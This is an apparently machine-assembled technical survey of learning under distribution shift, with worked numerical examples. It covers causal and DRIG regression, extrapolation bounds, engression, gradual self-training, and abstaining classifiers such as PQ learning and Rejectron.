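A causal model, which predicts Y only from its direct causes, has the same error under any change to the inputs, however large. Using one requires knowing the causes, and the mechanism for Y has to stay fixed. If a new factor raised the severity by t for every target patient, the error of the model with X₁ alone would be 1 + t². The causal model is also less accurate than least squares when little has changed, with twice the error at s = 0.

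### Trading accuracy for robustness with DRIG

A compromise is possible when the training data come from several environments, meaning source distributions in which the same variables received different disturbances. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It minimises

$$L_0(b)+\gamma\sum_{e}\omega_e\big(L_e(b)-L_0(b)\big)$$

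where b contains the model's coefficients, L_e is the squared loss in environment e, and the weights ω_e sum to 1. Environment 0 is the one with the smallest disturbances. With γ = 0 the method is least squares on that environment, and with γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. Larger values penalise any coefficient that makes the loss differ between environments.

Suppose a second hospital in the example gives its patients a low dose of the drug, with s = 2, and both environments have a weight of one half. A model that predicts (1 − b)X₁ + bX₂ has a loss of (1 − b)² + b² + b²s². The losses in the two environments therefore differ by 4b², and DRIG adds 2γb² to the loss at s = 0. DRIG then sets the weight on the protein level to b = 1/(2 + 2γ), which is also the best weight for a hospital that gives a dose with s² = 2γ, even though no training patient received that dose.

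| Model | Weight on X₂ | Covers s up to | Error at s = 0 | Error at s = 2 | Error at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, first hospital | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 25.50 |
| Least squares, both hospitals (γ = 1) | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 6.88 |
| Group DRO | 0.17 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 3.50 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 | 0.08 | 3.2 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.54 |
| DRIG, γ = 50 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
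| X₁ alone | 0 | any value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each model has the smallest possible worst-case error within the range given in the third column. Group DRO covers shifts only up to the largest one in the training data, whereas the user can set γ to cover larger shifts in the same direction.

The general theorem concerns linear models in which the causal relations are the same in every environment and in the target. Write v for the disturbances in the target and S_e for the matrix of average products of the disturbances in environment e. DRIG minimises the worst-case squared error over all targets for which

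$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\;\preceq\;S_0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\,(S_e-S_0)$$

The symbol ⪯ means that the left side is no larger than the right in any direction. The theorem requires environment 0 to have the smallest disturbances in this sense, and it does not account for sampling error. It allows hidden common causes and disturbances to Y, but γ extends the range only in directions where the training environments differ.

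An older method, anchor regression, extends the range only in directions where the environments have different means. Suppose the drug at the second hospital raised the protein level in some patients and lowered it in others, by an amount s with mean 0 and variance 4. DRIG would give the same results as in the table, because only the average of s² affects them. Anchor regression would keep a weight of 0.25 on the protein level for every γ, and its error at s = 10 would stay at 6.88.

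Without target data, γ has to be chosen from knowledge of the problem, as the radius of a ball does. With unlabelled target inputs, a variant called DRIG-A can choose γ and the environment weights so that the averages of the squares and products of the inputs match those in the target. In the example, the average of X₂² is 3 at the first hospital and 103 in a target with s = 10. Matching the target average gives γ = 50, which is the best choice.

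But target inputs can't show where the shift came from. Suppose that nobody in the target takes the drug and that every patient's disease is 10 units more severe for reasons unrelated to the pollutant. X₁ and X₂ then have the same joint distribution as before, so DRIG-A without labels again sets γ = 50. The protein level is now the only input that reflects the extra severity, and the model gives it almost no weight. Its squared error is 99, compared with 25.5 for least squares. A few target labels would reveal the mistake, because the average severity differs by 10 between the two cases.

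Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on gene activity in human cells. They used it to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, with data from 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten environments in which experimenters had disturbed one of the ten genes. The test environments involved disturbances to other genes. DRIG's worst error across 50 of them fell as γ rose, levelled off at a γ of about 5, and was lower than that of anchor regression or group DRO. These 50 were the environments in which least squares on undisturbed cells did worst, so the comparison with least squares is biased in DRIG's favour.

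In a second test, models trained on 784 intensive-care records from four regions of the United States predicted the later heart rates of 67 patients in Boston. DRIG had the lowest error, while anchor regression and group DRO did not improve on least squares on the pooled data. None of the training regions met the condition on environment 0, so DRIG's advantage does not follow from the theorem as stated above.

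### When training reveals only some directions of shift

Without data from the second hospital, nobody could tell whether the protein in the example affects the disease. The protein could make the disease worse or milder, and in either case hidden factors that influence both the protein and the disease could produce the same data at s = 0.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out what is achievable in this situation. They consider every causal model that fits the training data and take the worst case over all of them, as well as over the allowed shifts. For linear models, the worst-case squared error is

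$$\gamma'\,\big(C+\|\beta_{\text{new}}\|\big)^2+\text{error under shifts in known directions}$$

Here γ′ is the strength of the shift in directions that never varied between training environments, and β_new contains the model's coefficients in those directions. C is an upper bound on the size of the true causal coefficients in the same directions. This bound has to come from outside the data, and without it the worst case would be infinite.

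In the example, assume that the causal coefficients have a combined size of at most 1. At the two extremes, each extra unit of protein raises or lowers the severity by 1, so a drug effect of s = 10 raises or lowers the true severity by 10. The prediction of a model with weight b on the protein level changes by 10b, so in the worse of these two cases it is wrong by 10(1 + |b|), plus random error.

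Least squares, with b = 0.5, has a worst-case squared error of 225.5. The model with X₁ alone has 101, the lowest of any linear model. Adding one training hospital with s = 2 would lower that minimum to 0.99, because its data would show that extra protein leaves the severity unchanged. For a linear model, data with even a small shift in the right direction can therefore reduce the worst-case error more than any amount of extra data from the first hospital.

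When shifts in new directions are large, the best model gives no weight to those directions, and its worst-case error still grows in proportion to γ′. Kostin and colleagues prove that the error generally grows faster for least squares and anchor regression, and they report analogous results for DRIG. When shifts in new directions are very small, anchor regression is close to optimal. Their model does not allow the target to disturb Y itself or the hidden common causes.

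They also ran an experiment on gene activity, using data from the same source as the DRIG study. For each of 28 genes, the inputs were the three genes whose activity was most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which one of those three genes had been switched off. On test cells with the same gene switched off, anchor regression and DRIG did best. Once the test data also included cells with a different gene switched off, both did worse than least squares. The new method did better than all three, and its lead grew as the share of those cells increased.

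The two studies seem to disagree about whether DRIG beats least squares on new disturbances. This is probably because the first study had a training environment for each of the ten genes, while the second had only one for three inputs. New disturbances in the first study were therefore more likely to move the inputs in directions already seen in training. A user with unlabelled target inputs can check whether this holds by comparing the directions in which their means and variances have moved with those in the training environments.

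### Limits on behaviour outside the observed range

Without several environments, a guarantee outside the source support can come from assuming that the relationship between inputs and labels is regular. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that a function's derivatives are no more extreme outside the observed range than inside it. In the simplest version this applies to the slope. If f is the average label at each input and its slope lies between m and M in the source, then for any x above an observed point x₀

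$$f(x_0)+m\,(x-x_0)\;\le\;f(x)\;\le\;f(x_0)+M\,(x-x_0)$$

Suppose inputs range from 0 to 10, the slope there lies between 0.5 and 2, and f(10) = 12. If the slope stays within those bounds beyond 10, f(13) must lie between 13.5 and 18, and the interval is twice as wide at x = 16. The four-cell example used the same idea by limiting the rise in error between neighbouring cells to the largest rise in the source.

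With several inputs, the limits apply separately to each direction, which can make the bounds much tighter than a single Lipschitz constant would. If changing one input never affects the function's output in the source, the assumption implies that it never does elsewhere, so a target can be far away in that input without adding uncertainty. A second-order version limits the curvature instead of the slope. Its bounds are exact if the curvature is constant over the observed range, as for a straight line or a parabola, and otherwise widen with the square of the distance.

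Two results show how much the assumption provides:

- **The bounds are as tight as possible.** On a closed and bounded set of inputs, some functions that satisfy the assumption come arbitrarily close to each bound.
- **The midpoint is the safest prediction.** It minimises the worst-case expected squared error among all functions that satisfy the assumption and fit the source.

In the example, the midpoint at x = 13 is 15.75, and the average label differs from it by at most 2.25. If the label noise has variance 1, the worst-case expected squared error is 2.25² + 1 ≈ 6.06. If the same assumption holds for the 5th and 95th percentiles of the label, their bounds give an interval that contains the label with at least 90% probability at every x.

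These results use the exact function. In practice, one has to estimate its slopes from noisy data, which is much harder than estimating its values, particularly with many inputs. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that their estimated bounds converge to the true ones if the estimates of the function and its derivatives do. They also suggest dividing the width of the interval by the standard deviation of the noise, and being cautious about predictions for which this ratio is above 1. At x = 13, the ratio is 4.5.

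A good fit to the source data is not evidence that a model extrapolates well. Pfister and Bühlmann fitted straight lines to two simulated datasets, one linear and one curved, and the typical errors within the observed range were 0.31 and 0.30, respectively. Outside that range, the line was accurate for the linear dataset but misleading for the curved one. Intervals based on the slope assumption contained the true function in both cases, staying narrow for the linear dataset and widening for the curved one.

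If the assumption is false, the source data may contain no sign of it. A drug that helps a little more with each extra milligram may become toxic just above the highest dose in the trial. The method also cannot handle a category that is missing from the source. In the four-cell example, a slope fitted to the source data cannot predict cell D if D is an unrelated kind of input instead of the next point on a line.

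### Using noise to see beyond the range

Sometimes the labels contain information about inputs outside the support. Regression models usually add noise to the output, as in Y = g(X) + η. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) adds it to the input instead, as in Y = g(X + η). If the largest input is 10 and the noise can be as large as 2, the labels at that input contain information about g at points up to 12.

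The noise is not observed, but its distribution can be recovered from the full distribution of the labels. Suppose g(x) = x², inputs range from 3 to 10, and η is uniform between −2 and 2. The recovery then works as follows:

1. The median of η is zero, so the median label at each input x is g(x).
2. At x = 5, the 75th percentile of the labels is 36. This is also the median label at x = 6, so the 75th percentile of the noise must be 1.
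3. At x = 10, the 75th percentile of the labels is 121. Since the noise there is also 1, g(11) must be 121.

Repeating this for higher percentiles gives g for all values up to 12. A method that fits only the average label or the median would miss this information. Engression trains a neural network that takes an input and a random number and produces a simulated label. The loss is the average distance between real and simulated labels, minus half the average distance between two simulated labels for the same input. Without the second term, the network would learn to output the median whatever the random number was.

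The theorem allows an extra linear term, βX, and has four conditions:

- The noise is symmetric and never exceeds some limit η_max.
- The source support includes every input up to x_max.
- Every function g in the model class is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, and twice differentiable.
- The true model belongs to the class, and g is not linear.

With unlimited data, engression then recovers β, the noise distribution, and g up to x_max + η_max. More noise therefore allows extrapolation farther beyond x_max. If the noise is unbounded, the model determines g everywhere, but in a finite sample, estimates of g far beyond x_max depend on a few extreme labels.

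The range is shorter for high percentiles. In the example, the method can recover the median label for inputs up to 12, but the 75th percentile only up to 11, where it already depends on g(12). The average depends on all percentiles, so it is uncertain once x exceeds 10. If the slope of g never exceeds L, two models that fit the source equally well can differ in their average label at x = 11 by L/8 under engression and by L under ordinary regression.

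If the noise is added to the output, engression can give definite but wrong predictions. Shen and Meinshausen analyse a quadratic model with source data at only two inputs. When the noise assumption fails, engression converges to the straight line through the average labels at those inputs. For example, if the true curve is x + x² and the inputs are 1 and 2, the line is 4x − 2. At x = 10, the line gives 38, while the true value is 110. Shen and Meinshausen see the line as a useful fallback because ordinary regression has no unique solution with data at only two inputs, but the line has no error guarantee.

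Part of the assumption is testable on source data. When noise enters before a curved function, the labels spread out more where the curve is steep. A clear curve with the same spread everywhere is evidence against engression's model. But this doesn't test whether g keeps rising beyond the observed range.

Shen and Meinshausen also compared engression with least-squares regression on air-quality measurements, predicting one pollutant from another. They trained both on the quarter of the data with the lowest input values and tested them on higher values. They used networks with three to nine layers and trained each from ten random starting points. Both methods fitted the training range about equally well. The least-squares predictions scattered widely beyond that range, especially with more layers. Engression's predictions stayed close to the data for some distance beyond it and then began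 to diverge.

Gloria Buriticá and Sebastian Engelke proposed another method, progression, in their 2024 paper *Progression: an extrapolation principle for regression*. It rescales the input and the label according to their own distributions, then assumes that the relationship between them takes a simple form near the edge of the source data. This assumption comes from the statistics of extreme events and covers many models with noise on the output, which engression's theorem excludes. The method fits the relationship to the most extreme source examples, so it depends on a small part of the data and would miss a change in behaviour just beyond them.

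### A path of small steps

In some applications the shift happens gradually, and unlabelled data are available from along the way. Gradual self-training uses these data to carry the source labels to the target:

1. Train a model on the labelled source data.
2. Use it to label the inputs from the next point on the path.
3. Train a new model on those inputs and predicted labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the target.

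Suppose a sensor checks machine parts, half of them faulty. At first, readings are spread evenly between −3 and −1 for sound parts and between 1 and 3 for faulty ones, so the model uses a threshold of 0. The readings then drift upwards by 0.5 a month. After 20 months, sound parts read between 7 and 9 and faulty ones between 11 and 13. The original model now classifies every part as faulty, so its error is 50%. Self-training directly on the target data would not help, because the model would give every part the same label.

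With monthly data, the original threshold still labels every part correctly after one month. The new model's threshold is in the middle of the gap, at 0.5, so it can label the next month's parts. After 20 months the threshold is 10 and the error is still zero.

The method fails if the steps are too large. With data only every three months, the readings move by 1.5 between steps. At the first step, a quarter of the sound parts read above 0 and receive the wrong label, so the overall error is 12.5%. A threshold of 0 fits these labels perfectly, so training does not correct the mistake. At the next step, all the sound parts read above 0, and the error is 50%.

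The training loss is zero throughout, so it gives no warning, but the share of parts that the model classifies as faulty rises from 50% to 62.5% and then to 100%. This rise is a clear warning only if the class proportions are known to be stable, because a real increase in faults would also raise the share. Labelling a few parts at each step would be a more reliable check.

Intermediate data can resolve cases that source and target data alone cannot. For example, two clusters of points, one per class, might slowly rotate around their common centre until they have swapped places. The target inputs then have the same distribution as the source inputs, but every label has changed. The source model is wrong on every target input, and the error can't be detected from the target inputs. Gradual self-training can follow each cluster through the rotation, as long as the steps are small and the clusters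 stay apart.

Ananya Kumar, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang proved an error bound for this method in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, a paper from 2020. It covers linear classifiers whose coefficients have a combined size of at most R, which makes 1/R the margin they can keep between the boundary and the data. The class proportions must stay fixed, some classifier must do well at every step, and no part of a class may move by more than ρ per step, with ρ below 1/R. Leaving out sampling error and the loss of the best classifier, one step can multiply the loss by at most

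$$\frac{2}{1-\rho R}$$

The loss here also penalises correct predictions that are too close to the boundary. Over T steps the bound grows exponentially. In the sensor example, R = 1 and ρ = 0.5, so the factor is 4 per step and about a trillion over 20 steps. If the starting loss is zero, it stays at zero, but a starting loss of one in a billion makes the bound vacuous. Smaller steps do not help, because the factor never falls below 2 and the path has more steps. Kumar, Ma and Liang also construct a sequence of distributions on which the loss grows exponentially until it is large, so these assumptions alone cannot give a much better bound.

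A different set of assumptions removes the exponential. In *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, a paper from 2022, Haoxiang Wang, Bo Li and Han Zhao assume that the loss and the models change only gradually from one input to another. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their bound on the target error is

$$\varepsilon_0+T\Delta+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}$$

where ε₀ is the source error, Δ is the average Wasserstein distance between neighbouring distributions, and n is the number of examples at each step. The distance takes both inputs and labels into account.

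This bound is much better for long paths, but it does not explain why gradual self-training would beat the source model. The term TΔ is the length of the path, which is never less than the direct distance from source to target. Under similar assumptions, the source model's error on the target is at most its source error plus a multiple of that direct distance. In the sensor example both distances are 10, so both bounds are vacuous if the constants are near 1, even though gradual self-training has an error of zero and the source model has an error of 50%. The gap between the classes causes this difference, and the newer bound does not use it.

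In Kumar, Ma and Liang's experiments, the benefit of gradual self-training depended heavily on the type of shift. They trained a small network on handwritten digits rotated by up to 5 degrees and tested it on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Accuracy was about 33% with self-training directly on the target and about 88% with gradual self-training. For classifying people's sex in a century of American school portraits, the accuracies were about 77% and 84%. Rotation is an ideal case because every image changes slightly at each step. The portraits show different people from one year to the next, so the individual images do not change gradually in this way.

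## Abstaining where the training data say too little

Causal models, slope limits and gradual paths all extend a guarantee by adding an assumption about the target. Someone who cannot defend any of these assumptions can instead use a model that lowers its confidence or abstains where source data are sparse.

### Predictions that fade towards uniform

The milder response is robust bias-aware prediction, which Anqi Liu and Brian Ziebart proposed in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, a paper from 2014. It assumes covariate shift and a known density ratio. The user chooses some statistics of the labelled source data, such as how often each symptom occurs together with each disease. The method considers every label distribution that reproduces those statistics and finds the predictor with the lowest worst-case log loss on the target. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability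 that the model gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes are expensive. The solution has the form

$$\hat p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\frac{p_S(x)}{p_T(x)}\;\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\Big)$$

where φ contains the chosen statistics and θ the fitted coefficients. The fraction is the inverse of the density ratio. Suppose the coefficients alone would give a label log-odds of 3, a probability of 95%. In cell C under the near target, the fraction is 1/3, so the log-odds fall to 1 and the probability to 73%. In D under the far target, the fraction is zero and the probability is 50%, whatever the coefficients are.

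A user who guesses at random in D has an expected error of 0.415 on the far target, which equals the lower bound for any method that always answers. The benefit of abstaining is in the log loss. In D, a uniform prediction has a log loss of 0.69 per input whichever label is correct, while a model that is 95% sure and wrong has a loss of 3.0.

With many features, the method can become too cautious. If ten independent features each have a fraction of 1/3, their product is 1/59,049, and the prediction is nearly uniform even though the input lies inside the source support.

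### PQ learning

A model that may abstain can have a low error on the inputs it answers, but a useful definition must also stop it from refusing everything. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proposed such a definition, PQ learning, where P stands for the source distribution and Q for the target. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and returns a model together with a rule for which inputs to answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must meet two conditions:

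- **Few refusals on the source.** The model refuses at most a share ε of source inputs.
- **Few mistakes on the target.** At most a share ε of target inputs receive a wrong answer.

The conditions must hold for every pair of source and target input distributions, however far apart. The only required link between the two is that a single function, from a known class of limited complexity, labels both without error.

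The second condition counts mistakes as a share of all target inputs, including the refused ones. In the four-cell example, a model that refuses D is wrong on 6.5% of all inputs in the far target, but on 21.7% of the inputs it answers. If a model answered only 10% of a target, an ε of 0.05 would allow half of its answers to be wrong.

### How Rejectron chooses what to refuse

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for inputs on which the source data leave the label open. With n source examples and n target inputs, it works as follows:

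1. Train a model h that makes no mistakes on the source examples.
2. Search the class for an alternative c that agrees with h on every source example but disagrees with it on as many unrefused target inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the target sample, refuse all inputs on which c and h differ, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer everything that remains.

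Step 2 is ordinary training on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains n + 1 copies of each source example, labelled by h, and one copy of each target input that has not been refused, given the opposite label to the one h assigns. Disagreeing with h on a single source example therefore adds more errors than disagreeing with h on all the target inputs can remove.

Suppose every input in a cell has the same label, and the class contains every labelling of the four cells. On the far target, the first alternative agrees with h in A, B and C and reverses h's label in D. The two disagree on 70% of the target, so Rejectron refuses D. No other alternative fits the source, so Rejectron stops and answers B and C.

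Whether Rejectron abstains on D depends on the class of classifiers. Suppose the cells lie in order on a line, and the class contains only thresholds that switch from 0 to 1. If the labels are 0 in A and B and 1 in C, every threshold that fits the source gives D the label 1, so Rejectron labels D even though the training data include no labelled examples there. If A, B and C all have the label 0, the switch could come just before D, so Rejectron abstains on D.

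The proof first bounds the errors on the target sample, then the refusals on the source. The true labelling function is always one of the possible alternatives, because it fits the source perfectly. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the target sample among the unrefused inputs, the search would find an alternative at least as good as the true function, and Rejectron would continue. Rejectron never refuses a source example it trained on. Each round removes more than a share ε of the target sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and a rule built from so few alternatives cannot refuse many new source inputs.

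With probability at least 1 − δ, the model refuses at most ε* of the source and gives wrong answers on at most 2ε* of the target, where

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the class is. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the error bound is vacuous for n = 1,000. For n = 100,000 the limits are 9.9% for refusals and 19.9% for mistakes, and for a million they are 3.4% and 6.8%.

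Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove the square root in general, because for some classes the sum of the two rates is at least of order √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled target inputs. Without shift, the error shrinks like d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the guaranteed rates therefore takes about four times as many labels in PQ learning, compared with about twice as many in ordinary learning.

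### How much of the target goes unanswered

PQ learning sets no fixed limit on refusals in the target. If source and target have no inputs in common, a model can refuse the whole target and still meet the definition. Goldwasser and colleagues prove only a relative limit:

$$\text{refusals on the target}\;\le\;\text{refusals on the source}+\mathrm{TV}(\text{source},\text{target})$$

The right side is at least 0.8 for the far target and at least 0.3 for the near target. The near-target value is needlessly high, because the density ratio there is at most 3 and the refusal rate on the target is therefore at most three times the rate on the source. A model that refuses 2% of the source refuses at most 6% of the near target.

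A user can measure the actual share of inputs the model refuses on held-out target data, because counting refusals takes no labels. If the model refuses 700 of 1,000 inputs, the true share is within about three percentage points of 70%. Dividing the bound on mistakes by the share of inputs answered then gives a bound on the error rate among the answers.

Confidence scores alone cannot replace the target sample. An adversary who finds one input that the model gets wrong can submit it many times. Each copy looks normal, so the repetition can be detected only from the input's unusually high frequency. New diseases can have the same effect, as when models trained on scans from before 2019 were given scans showing COVID-19.

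Goldwasser and colleagues also tested a variant that ignores the source labels and refuses an input if two classifiers that agree on the source data can disagree on that input. It works with any number of classes but may refuse more than necessary. They trained it on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. The variant had high accuracy, and most of the letters it refused were capitals.

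### Putting a price on refusals

When a refused case goes to a human expert, the user may know what a refusal costs. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge α for each refusal and 1 for each mistake. Their method, min-max abstention, gives every target input a probability of refusal. It chooses these probabilities to minimise the highest cost that any labelling function consistent with the source data could produce. The expected cost per target input is at most

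$$\alpha\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\text{source},\text{target})+\frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}$$

With α = 0.1, d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.084 for the far target and 0.034 for the near one. The second term is about the same as in learning without shift. The method avoids the square root in PQ learning because it minimises loss on the target directly and sets no separate limit on source refusals. However, the bound holds on average over samples, and one that holds with high probability must include an extra term of order α/√n.

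A low cost does not mean that the model is useful. A model that refused the entire far target would cost only 0.1.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole target

Testable learning with distribution shift instead accepts or rejects the entire target sample. When one function in the class labels both domains without error, the guarantee simplifies to a target error of at most ε after acceptance.

Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, describe a simple tester from the paper that introduced this model. The source inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the true labelling function is a flat boundary through the origin:

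1. Train on the source. With enough data, the trained boundary is within a small angle of the true one.
2. Mark the inputs on which two boundaries within that angle could disagree.
3. Accept the target if only a small share of its inputs, of order ε, are marked.

In two dimensions, suppose the angle between the trained and true boundaries is at most one degree. The marked inputs then form two wedges around the trained boundary, which together span 4 of 360 degrees and contain 1.1% of the source. Outside the wedges, the trained boundary always gives the right label. A target a thousand units from the origin passes if few of its points lie in the wedges, while a nearby target inside them fails. Distance from the source doesn't matter because the true boundary is assumed to be straight. If it bends far from the origin, the tester can accept a target on which the model is always wrong.

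The same wedges define a PQ learner that abstains on inputs inside them and answers the rest. It abstains on 1.1% of source inputs and makes no mistakes on the inputs it answers.

### From one decision to many

A PQ learner, which can refuse single inputs, is easily turned into a tester, which accepts or rejects a whole sample. The tester accepts the target sample if the learner refuses few of its inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do the reverse, turning any efficient tester into an efficient PQ learner when the tester works for every source distribution and the labels are binary. This is surprising because refusing single inputs seems harder than rejecting a whole sample.

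If the tester accepts the target, the PQ learner answers everything. A rejection also provides information, because it means that the tester can tell the target sample from a source sample. From this, Klivans and colleagues construct a rule that is slightly better than chance at telling whether a single input came from the source or the target. They use such rules to divide the input space and run the tester again on each part. The process ends with three types of region:

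- Where the tester accepts, the learner uses the model it returns.
- Where target inputs greatly outnumber source inputs, the learner refuses to answer.
- Where source inputs greatly outnumber target inputs, any answer will do, because mistakes there hardly affect target error.

On the far target, D would end up in a refused region, while A, which never occurs in the target, could receive any label.

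Because of this equivalence, results on the difficulty of PQ learning also apply to testers. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) showed that PQ learning is as hard as reliable learning, in which the learner must avoid nearly all false positives, or nearly all false negatives, when labels are noisy. They place the difficulty of PQ learning between that of learning from clean labels and that of learning with arbitrary noise. For example, a conjunction ("fever and cough and no rash") is easy to learn in the ordinary setting, but an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would solve the long-standing open problem of learning rules that join many conjunctions with "or". Klivans and colleagues conclude that the same obstacle applies to testers for flat boundaries, even when no input lies close to the boundary. An efficient tester therefore needs extra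 information or some restriction on the source distribution.

One kind of extra information is the labels of inputs that the learner chooses. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient PQ learner for flat boundaries that works under any source distribution, provided the learner can request labels for inputs within the source support before it sees the target. In practice, this needs an expert who can label inputs that the learner constructs.

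Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, would be easier to build with standard software than Rejectron. It first splits the inputs by the trained model's label. Within each part, it trains classifiers to flag target inputs but almost no source inputs, and abstains on whatever they flag. The split is necessary. Suppose the source contains two opposite points on a circle, the target adds another opposite pair, and every boundary passes through the centre. No boundary can separate both source points from both new ones. After the split, each part contains one source point and one new point, which a boundary can separate.

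### Tolerating small shifts

Many efficient testers compare moments, which are averages of products of the features, between the target and a well-behaved source, so they are sensitive to tiny changes in the distribution. If 0.1% of a standard normal distribution moves to the value 100, the total variation distance is only 0.001, but the average square rises from 1 to about 11. A tester that required the averages to match would reject the entire target because of that 0.1%.

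Goel and colleagues require only that no squared polynomial have a much larger average on the answered target inputs than on the source inputs. If some polynomial violates this, they find a threshold for its squared value above which target inputs greatly outnumber source inputs, refuse every input above it, and repeat. In the example, the method can refuse inputs near 100 and keep the rest. When the source distribution is normal, this method gave the first PQ learners for general flat boundaries whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features. It also gave testers that must accept any target distribution within a total variation distance of order ε from the source.

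The proof needs two low-degree polynomials, one never above the labelling function and one never below it, with a small average squared gap between them on the source. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) requires only a small average gap. The difference matters when rare inputs have large gaps. For example, a gap of 10 on 0.1% of inputs adds 0.01 to the average gap but 0.1 to the average squared gap.

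Their method also uses the trained model's predictions to choose which inputs to refuse. Among the inputs the model labels 1, it searches for a polynomial whose average is much larger over the target than over the source, then refuses the inputs responsible for the difference. It does the same for the inputs labelled 0, and repeats until no such polynomial remains. The name comes from Chow parameters, which are averages of a classifier's output multiplied by products of features.

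Chandrasekaran and colleagues limit only how many times larger the target averages can be than the source averages, because refusing inputs cannot always make the two equal. Suppose the source is uniform between −1 and 1, the target is uniform between 0 and 1, and the model labels positive inputs 1 and all others 0. The average label is 0.5 on the source and 1 on the target. A learner that refuses few source inputs has to keep nearly all of the target, so no choice of refusals could make these averages match.

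The next table compares running times for a fixed error and refusal rate, with d features.

| Labelling functions | Source inputs | Best earlier method | Iterative Chow filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of a fixed number of flat boundaries | log-concave, a family that includes the normal distribution | none | polynomial in d |
| Quadratic boundaries | uniform on binary features | exponential in d | polynomial in d |
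| Conjunctions joined by "or", total size s | uniform on binary features | d to a power of about √s | d to a power of order (log s)² |

The improvements are large in theory, but the methods may still be slow in practice. With d = 100 features, a running time of d¹⁰ means 10²⁰ steps.

For regression with neural networks, the covariance test described at the start does not choose which single inputs to refuse.

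### Noisy labels

The definitions so far require one function to label everything correctly. If even the best function makes some mistakes on the source, those mistakes may be concentrated where the target has most of its inputs. For a model that refuses at most a share η of the source, Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that wrong answers make up at most

$$\lambda_T+\frac{\lambda_S+\text{opt}}{\eta}+\varepsilon$$

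of the target. Here λ_S and λ_T are the source and target errors of the function with the lowest combined error, and opt is the lowest source error of any function in the class. With λ_T = 0.02, λ_S = opt = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the bound is 0.22 + ε. Doubling the permitted refusals lowers it to 0.12 + ε.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some amplification of error is unavoidable. If the best shared function has an error rate of 0.01 in both domains, no learner can in general keep the rates of wrong answers and refusals both below the order of √0.01 = 0.1.

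For the four-cell model, opt and λ_S are both 0.051. If a single label is always correct in D, λ_T is 0.065, so the bound for the far target with η = 0.2 is 0.575 + ε. A model that refuses only D errs on 0.065 of the target. The bound is much higher because it must also hold when source mistakes are concentrated in the worst place.

The testers' guarantee of λ + opt + ε, where λ is the lowest combined error and opt is the best achievable error, has a related weakness in that it is loose even without any shift. In that case λ is twice opt, so the guarantee is 3 opt + ε. If opt is 0.051, the guarantee is 0.153 + ε, although ordinary learning can get close to 0.051.

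Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposes a stricter test. The shift multiaccuracy error of a model h is

$$\max_{f}\Big(\Pr_T[h(x)\ne f(x)]-\Pr_S[f(x)\ne y]\Big)$$

where f ranges over the class. If this is at most ε, no function with a low source error disagrees with h on much of the target. The formula contains no target labels, so a learner can estimate it from the available data.

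As in the proof of the Ben-David bound, the model's target error is at most its disagreement with the best shared function on the target plus that function's target error. The disagreement is at most the function's source error plus ε, so the total is at most λ + ε. This removes opt from the guarantee. Without shift, the example's guarantee falls from 0.153 to 0.102, and a further reduction recovers the opt + ε error of ordinary learning.

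In the four-cell example, an alternative that reverses the model's label in D disagrees with the model on 70% of the far target and has a source error of 0.051. The shift multiaccuracy error is therefore at least 0.649, and the tester rejects the far target. It would probably reject the near target too. If the class contains every labelling of the cells, even a model with randomised predictions has a shift multiaccuracy error of at least 0.144 on the near target. Importance weighting can still estimate the model's error there because, unlike the tester, it assumes covariate shift.

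Stavropoulos also proves that the stricter test takes a lot of computation for flat boundaries with a normal source. A broad family of algorithms, including many versions of gradient descent, needs a running time of at least d to a power of order 1/ε.

### Stopping partway through a task

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, where a model copies an expert making a sequence of decisions, each of which affects what comes next. The learner sees the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations in a test environment. For a self-driving car, the training data might come from a fleet with full sensors and the test data from dashcam videos that do not record the steering.

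SeqRejectron chooses a main policy and a small set of other policies, called validators, that all fit the demonstrations. The model follows the main policy until at least one validator would act differently, then stops. It must stop only rarely in the training environment. In the test environment, its expected cost before stopping must be at most ε above the expert's.

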